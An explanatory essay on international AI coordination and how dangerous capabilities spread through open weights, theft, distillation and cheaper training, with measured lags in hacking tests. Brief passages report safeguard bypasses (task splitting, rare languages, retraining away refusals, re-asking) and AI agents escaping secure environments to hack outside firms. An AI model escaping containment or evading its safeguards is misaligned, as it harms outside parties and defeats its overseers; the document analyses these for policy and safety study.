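# International coordination when dangerous AI capabilities can spread to any developer

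## The argument and the ideas it needs

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments to manage jointly the risks that AI creates for all of them. So far it has consisted mostly of summits, joint declarations and shared scientific assessments, and some people want binding treaties. Much of the case for it rests on an argument about how AI abilities spread:

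1. Once one developer has reached a dangerous capability, many others can reach it later.
2. The harm that the capability makes possible crosses borders.
3. The safeguards that a cautious developer chooses do not bind the others.
4. Defences cannot fully absorb the harm.

Therefore a country's safety depends on the least cautious developer in the world, whatever rules the country has made at home.

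In this argument, a developer is any company, laboratory, state body or group that trains or modifies AI models. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to run a cyberattack unaided or to help make a biological weapon. The least cautious developer is the one that takes the fewest precautions among those able to produce or release a given dangerous capability.

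That last condition matters because a reckless group with a few ordinary computers does not count while the capability is out of its reach. As the capability spreads, more developers have it, and each newcomer can lower the minimum level of caution among them but cannot raise it. A government might have good grounds to trust the two or three developers who hold a capability today, but much weaker grounds once there are thirty.

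### Models, weights and safeguards

The models at issue are general-purpose ones, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs a huge number of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand, which is one reason they cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do.

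Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power and a lot of human labour. This is usually when developers train the model to refuse harmful requests.

Compute is the computing power used to make a model (training compute) and to run it each time someone gives it a task (inference compute). Inference compute now affects capability too, because models solve harder problems when they can work through more intermediate steps before answering. Two groups with identical weights may therefore get different abilities from them, depending on how much compute each can use to run the model.

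According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all of that money goes into finding the right weights. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without repeating the search. Developers without the file can reach a similar capability by training their own model or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

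The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. That level depends on whether unreleased models count, since leading companies use more capable systems internally than those they sell.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Filters that screen what users type and what the model produces are separate software on the developer's servers. Monitoring users and banning them also happen outside the weights. None of these safeguards is fully reliable, even when the developer controls everything. Users have got round refusals by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or by asking in a language that was rare in the training data. One project that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

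People can use a closed-weight model only through a service the developer controls, such as a website or a programming interface. This keeps all the layers of protection in place and lets the developer fix a fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because the developer has not released the training code and data. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, and no one monitors how they use the model. Refusals are trained into the weights, but a modest amount of further training can remove them. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix.

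Developers can address this before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also stress that open weights let researchers examine the models, hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people in poorer countries adapt models they could never have afforded to train.

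### Three sources of harm

"Harm" in the four premises covers three rather different chains of events.

Misuse by an outsider occurs when someone other than the developer uses a model to do harm that the developer did not intend. For example, a criminal group might use it to write malicious code, or a terrorist might ask it for help with a pathogen. The outsider needs only access, and can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra protections after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

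An accident or a loss of control at the developer can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for that. Smaller accidents do happen. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. Such failures can occur before the developer has released anything, so it makes no difference whether a model's weights are open or closed. The risk depends on how carefully the developer trains, tests and contains its own systems.

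Deliberate use by a state is a separate case, because safeguards against outsiders do not restrain a model's owner. A government may build a model, or take over one that a company has built, to attack a rival's networks or strengthen its armed forces. "Least cautious" does not quite describe such a government, which may be extremely careful in other respects while disregarding the harm to its target.

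Other writers group the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to decide for themselves, come from the widespread use of AI across society rather than from a single developer's lapse. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, lists catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control.

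### Who has made the argument

British ministers brought a version of this argument into diplomacy in 2023, when they had to defend inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom was about to host at Bletchley Park. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes a statement by James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, that the government could not "keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI" if it shut out one of the leading nations in the technology. The UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a written answer to a question about what the invitation would mean for national security, repeats the sentence word for word and adds that the risks of frontier AI are "inherently international in nature". Cleverly had already made the broader point that no country alone would solve the challenges AI poses when Bletchley Park announced the summit.

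Prime Minister Sunak (2023) made the same argument a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*: "AI does not respect borders. So we cannot do this alone." Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went a little further in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, an interview from the week of the summit. He argued that the world would not be safe if China used one method of ensuring safety and everyone else used another. Both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration, and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, took this as proof that a serious strategy had to start by engaging all the leading AI powers.

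These statements are narrower than the four-premise argument. Ministers spoke of *leading* nations, whereas the argument concerns any developer who can reach the capability. The two are equivalent only while the leaders are the only ones who can reach it. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, an agreement among the leading powers would leave out some of the developers who can reach them, unless those powers could also control what the rest can do.

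Both the British and Chinese sides expressed concern about the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reported that senior Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, had explicitly called for measures to prevent the loss of human control over AI. This is evidence that Beijing shares one of the worries, but not that Chinese leaders accept the conclusion about the least cautious developer.

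*International Governance*, a textbook by the French research centre CeSIA, states the argument more fully. It asks whether countries can just regulate AI within their own borders and answers "no, not effectively", for three reasons. First, no country has a monopoly on development, so developers under laxer rules could still build and deploy systems that affect the whole world. Second, the risks are global. Third, governments may hold back from strict rules for fear of falling behind, which lowers standards everywhere. The first two reasons cover most of the four premises, but the list doesn't address whether defences could absorb the harm. The third adds an explanation of why some countries' rules might be lax to begin with.

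A more academic literature reaches a similar conclusion through economics. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Britain, China and elsewhere, starts from the idea of a public good. Everyone can enjoy such a good, and one person's use does not diminish it; the usual example is a stable climate. If AI safety is like this, a company or country that invests in it pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to wait for others to invest. The paper traces the idea through several international statements, including one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety held in Venice in 2024 and the report of a UN advisory body.

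Their argument does not depend on a reckless developer. They predict too little safety overall even if every developer is moderately careful. Unlike the four premises, their argument also allows for an exception, since a very powerful state might find it worthwhile to fund a good deal of safety by itself, whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately in this way could still set off further racing.

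In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) start from rivalry between states. They note that a system built in one jurisdiction may do damage in a rival one, and that rivals have long cooperated on dangers neither could manage alone. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet warheads were harder to set off without orders. The reasoning is the same for AI, with the large difference that very few states had warheads.

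Expert bodies now supply much of the evidence cited for the premises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* grew out of Sunak's proposal, made before the Bletchley summit, for an international panel on the state of AI science. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its evidence for the premises is in separate chapters. Bengio and colleagues write that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models; that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove; and that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to "less-cautious competitors". They make no specific policy recommendations, so readers have to build the case for coordination from these findings themselves.

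Newer statements are blunter. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations released in July 2026, warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In the Security Council speech that September, Bengio described a threat that none of the members "can contain alone", and asked governments to agree that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. The four premises would lead one to expect such a demand, addressed to everyone. But the developers Bengio had in mind were the leading companies racing one another at the frontier, not those that might catch up later.

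### How the argument could fail

Each premise is an empirical or theoretical claim, and each could be false while the other three were true. The consequences would differ.

If a capability took so much compute that only a handful of developers ever reached it, the least cautious of them would still matter, but a government could identify them all and deal with them one at a time. If the harm stayed inside the developer's country, foreign governments could leave the matter to that country's laws. Safeguards would bind others if they could get the capability only through a cautious developer's service, or if one country's rules in practice governed firms elsewhere.

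The premise about defences depends on the word "fully". Bengio and colleagues divide what they call societal resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can stock vaccines. Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as uneven and largely untested against AI-related harm. No defence stops everything, so the practical question is how much damage would remain and whether a country could tolerate it.

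The step from the premises to the conclusion also assumes that one careless developer is enough to undo the care of all the rest, which economists call a weakest-link rule. If the damage instead grew with the number of careless developers, persuading half of them to improve would help a lot even if the worst never changed. The argument needs testing separately for each danger, because a premise may hold for help with a biological weapon but fail for some kinds of cyberattack, or hold for misuse but fail for accidents.

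## How a capability passes from one developer to others

The first premise of the argument is that once one developer has reached a dangerous capability, many others can eventually reach it too. A developer can get the finished model, or pay to use it, and then needs only the inference compute to run it. Or it can train its own model with the same capability, which takes training compute, data and skilled staff. Copying a model is far cheaper than training one, but it is only possible if the developer can get someone else's weights.

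| Route | What the receiver needs | Main cost | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Chips to run the model | Inference compute | The developer's decision not to publish |
| Stealing weights | A way into the developer's systems, then chips to run the model | The break-in, then inference compute | The developer's security |
| Renting compute or model access abroad | An account with a provider | Usage fees | Checks on customers, bans |
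| Training a similar model | Training compute, data, skilled staff | Experiments and the final training run | Scarce chips, secrecy about methods |
| Distillation | Outputs of a stronger model, plus a weaker model to train | Queries and further training | Limits on access to the stronger model |

### Downloading published weights

A developer that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train it, but still has to run it, and the largest models need several specialised chips at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given score on standard tests, or benchmarks, has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some of this fall comes from competition among sellers. For open models alone, after adjusting for cheaper chips, the fall was about threefold a year. Part of that is presumably due to newer models that do the same work with fewer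 operations, so the cost of running a particular older model will fall more slowly.

In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best released closed models by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both could be true, since a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at breaking into networks.

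Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nothing can stop the capability from spreading through them. Until then, the spread depends on the developer's decision to publish, and companies change their minds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples in both directions. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, and the company later moved towards closed ones. China's Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after its competitor DeepSeek succeeded with an open one. If most companies stopped publishing weights, this would reduce the spread only a little, because a single release supplies everyone.

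### Stealing weights

A thief who copies a developer's weights gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open-weight model. But the stolen model may be one whose weights the developer chose never to publish, or one it has not yet released in any form. The thief then gets frontier capabilities without the usual delay, and can get around the developer's safeguards as easily as users of an open-weight model can.

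Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as sophisticated attackers who might try to steal a model. An intelligence service that stole a valuable model would have good reason to keep the copy to itself, so the theft would add only one holder of the capability. A thief who posted the weights online would make the model available for anyone to download.

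The main obstacle to theft is the developer's own security, and how good that has to be depends on the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) catalogued 38 ways of gaining access to a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A company could be well protected against criminals and still be vulnerable to a foreign government. Security also varies between companies, so if two of them hold the same dangerous capability, a thief can target the one with weaker security.

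### Renting compute or access abroad

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer that cannot buy advanced chips at home may be able to use them in another country's data centre. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions this, along with smuggling, as a way for Chinese companies to get more compute. Renting chips makes the other routes easier, because a developer can use the chips to run downloaded or stolen weights or to train a new model, but it does not pass on a capability by itself. The cloud company can refuse customers, though it may not know who they really are or what they are using the chips for.

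Renting access to a finished closed-weight model is more direct, though the original developer's safeguards stay in place. The provider has less control if it offers fine-tuning, which, as Pilz and colleagues point out, lets customers partly retrain a version of the model for their own purposes. Access alone may be enough for someone who wants help with one attack. But the provider can withdraw access, so a developer that wants a lasting capability has to obtain model weights or produce its own.

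### Training a similar model

Training a model independently is the most expensive route, but it is also the hardest for the original developer to block because it needs no access to anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues explain that this route opens to more developers over time because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Training a model to classify the images in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 but only 5 dollars by 2021.

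They trace falls like this to two kinds of improvement. Better and cheaper chips give more computing operations per dollar, which is *hardware price-performance*. Better algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given result, which is *algorithmic efficiency*. If a developer spends *i* dollars, the hardware turns this into a budget of *b* operations, and the algorithms turn that budget into a model with performance *p*:

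*b* = H(*i*) and *p* = A(*b*), so *p* = A(H(*i*))

The combined function A(H(*i*)) is called compute efficiency. It is often described as hardware price-performance times algorithmic efficiency. Strictly, it is one function applied to the result of another, but multiplying works if better algorithms act like a larger budget of operations. For example, if after a year a dollar buys one and a half times as many operations, and each operation does the work of two, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls to a third.

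Now imagine a graph of performance against money spent. As compute efficiency improves, the whole curve moves, and this has two consequences:

- The *access effect*: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it.
- The *performance effect*: a given sum of money buys higher performance, so every developer can do better than before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how capabilities spread with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. At first, none of them can reach "Capability X". The large investor reaches it after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large investor has reached something more powerful. Large investors therefore reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, even as older capabilities spread.

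The simple version assumes constant spending, equal access to improvements, and no way to get a capability except by training for it. The first two assumptions fail in ways that mostly help the leaders. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4, so competitors have to rediscover some of the methods or wait for them to leak. The third assumption fails whenever someone publishes or steals a model's weights, which helps developers who are behind the leaders.

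Large investors usually develop a capability first, but some dangerous capabilities may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, released the same year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small laboratory might be the first to build such a tool.

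When a capability appears first in the largest models, some time passes before many others can reproduce it. Heim and Pilz call this time the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Governments and leading companies can use it to find out what the capability does and to build defences, though its usefulness depends on how long it lasts.

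### How quickly the price falls

Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four. The cost would reach $1 million after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3).

A threefold fall now looks slow. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the evidence on how fast better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability. The author's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by about 49% a year since 2023, as Epoch AI estimates from sales figures and purchase prices. Together, these cut the cost about fifteenfold a year,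 so the $100 million run would cost $1 million after about 1.7 years.

The wait is again about 4.2 years with the twofold figure, and about 1.1 years with the fiftyfold figure, so the threefold rate in the first calculation corresponds to the slow end of the current range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute required halves every two months.

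The Epoch essay itself suggests not putting much weight on any of these numbers when making a decision, and there are good reasons for this caution. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so each trend is estimated from a handful of models. Across the published studies, the error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies also train models to do well on benchmarks, which may make progress look faster than it is.

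An average rate of progress may also overstate the gains available to a small developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at one small scale of training, and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. A developer trying to match a $100 million training run for $1 million has much less compute, so it may miss some of these gains. It is unclear how much this matters at the frontier, because extrapolating from these experiments to the largest models spans five orders of magnitude.

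The price of the final training run also leaves out the difficult engineering that training at scale requires and the experiments that take up most of AI companies' compute. Followers can skip some of these experiments because they know the goal is achievable and may have heard roughly how the leader reached it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

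If training costs keep falling, the need for chips will be less of an obstacle. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough.

### Whether the leaders' advantage lasts

According to Pilz and colleagues, leading developers stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the lead shrinks even without a hard ceiling, because each extra unit of compute improves performance less than the last.

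They compare a leader, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends 1,000 dollars on training every time. Both start with the same budget and both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls with compute, *C*, according to an equation fitted to earlier models:

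loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The 1.7 is a minimum that no amount of compute can lower. The meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

With these numbers, the gap in loss between the leader and the meek developer grows to a peak of about 0.2 after a little more than three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak. The date of the peak is sensitive to the equation used, and an older estimate of how loss responds to compute moves it to about ten years.

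The real-world evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best cheap-to-run models had rapidly caught up with the best models overall on a benchmark of general knowledge. They had no good data on training compute, so they used model size as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap seemed constant or growing. They are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models, as many now do.

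A lot depends on whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in anything we care about. In chess, for example, a budget smartphone can now beat any human champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage for that purpose, though it would still beat the phone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, turns this into a general result.

One way to study how a capability spreads is to imagine two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, and ask whether the gap in their performance eventually shrinks to zero.

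If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between developers always closes eventually. A test score cannot exceed 100%, for example, so the slower developer eventually catches up. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of *C*). Most unlimited measures in use grow faster than that, including the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The same progress can therefore look like convergence on one measure and a lasting lead on another.

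Fogelson and colleagues distinguish harms that depend on crossing a fixed capability threshold from harms that keep growing with capability. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is closer to the first kind. Once a cheap model can do it reliably, it matters little that an expensive model could do it better. The number of targets an attacker can hit and the speed of an attack against active defenders have no obvious limit, so the best-funded developers may keep an advantage in these areas. Even where other developers eventually catch up, the gap can widen for years first.

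Recent data from OpenAI suggest that a leader can still speed up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company kept out of training. Since early 2026, this loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the cause is a method that only OpenAI has, its competitors will not share the gain until they discover the method too. Provided that some progress still reaches everyone, Fogelson and colleagues expect convergence on limited measures to happen despite this kind of secrecy, but to take longer.

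### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer spend less on training by using a stronger model as a teacher. The developer sends the teacher a set of questions or tasks, discards the poor answers, often using software to score them, and trains its own "student" model on the rest. The student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour from these examples, without receiving the teacher's weights.

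AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several cases. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer can reuse expensive answers like these repeatedly as data.

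Distillation takes a modest amount of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that about 4 billion tokens (short chunks of text) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens.

The savings are harder to estimate. The same essay guesses that distillation makes up for several-fold of a tenfold gap in compute between a developer and a leader, but probably not all of it. Very small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers also need large-scale training by trial and error to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. And they can distil only from models they can access,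 so a leader can hold them back by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

Distillation has become a subject of diplomatic dispute between the US and China. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressively distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common in other countries and is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

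The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Good engineering may account for most of what a Chinese model can do, but American companies have good engineers too, so it does not obviously explain why the gap would narrow. Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader, but Epoch AI's estimate suggests that it could not have closed a tenfold gap in compute on its own. No public evidence shows how much engineering and distillation each contributed to any particular Chinese model.

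Distillation saves the most when a developer wants one narrow skill rather than a broad range. This could make it well suited to copying a single dangerous capability, as long as the teacher model will supply the examples. A closed model that refuses to discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous gives the student model little to learn from. Refusals are much less of an obstacle in programming, because the examples that make a student model better at finding software flaws may look the same as ordinary work.

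## How long the delay is

How long governments and companies have to prepare for a dangerous capability depends on training costs, distillation, theft and decisions to publish. Forecasting all of these together would be very hard, but it is easier to look at how long recent capabilities took to spread. Researchers usually measure the *capability lag* of open-weight models, which is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its first appearance in a model that anyone can download. This lag reflects the combined effect of whatever methods a developer used to catch up.

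### Measuring the lag

To calculate a lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed-weight model that scored at least as well, and subtract the release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached Kimi's level.

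Even this simple calculation depends on the choice of dates. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next strong release shortens it, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure. Moonshot had also been selling access to the model since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. That date matters more for a criminal willing to use Moonshot's own service, but someone who wants to retrain the model or avoid monitoring has to wait for the weights.

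For earlier releases, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Averages from a different index are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and the average for early 2026 was four months.

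### Hacking tests in July 2026

The lag for one dangerous capability can be longer or shorter than a general index suggests. The most detailed evidence is on hacking, and much of it comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. The study was AISI's first public estimate of the lag and covered two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

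The first part used 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded the tasks by who could typically solve them. Eighteen suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

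GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million.

In the second part, the models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps from when the attacker first gets in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro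 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks and the higher one from the ranges. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or could not sustain a long plan. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

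The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |
| One narrow task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may vary. The costs per task compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro, on the tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help with steps that the model sometimes gets right, but would be little use if every run stalled at the same step.

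Safeguards barely affected the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI overcame these refusals by asking again a few times. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its setup for them.

### Catching up with a jump at the frontier

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen. The open-weight models in AISI's July study had matched only closed models from before this jump, and AISI warned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

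*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication of the delay. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model got in turning each flaw into a working attack, or "exploit". K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did.

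On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, and the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If each run had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made seven runs would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷).

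The institutes reported these gaps in scores without converting them into months. A large gap in scores can correspond to a short lag if the best models have just improved sharply. K3 came out about three months after the April models and still scored well below the newest closed models. The test could not show whether open-weight models would need another month or another year to match them.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that Zhipu's new model could build complete exploits on its own. The researchers' employer, Anthropic, had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model able to do this for sophisticated attacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in drawing attention to such failings,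 but its view that the model is good at hacking is consistent with CAISI's assessment from the same month.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also examined GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Their longer figure is compatible with Anthropic's five months because Fasano and colleagues looked at when an open-weight model could do a certain kind of work at all, while Lee and Barry looked at when the best closed models had reached the same overall score.

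AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes newer tests on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July, while openly available models had become better at hacking.

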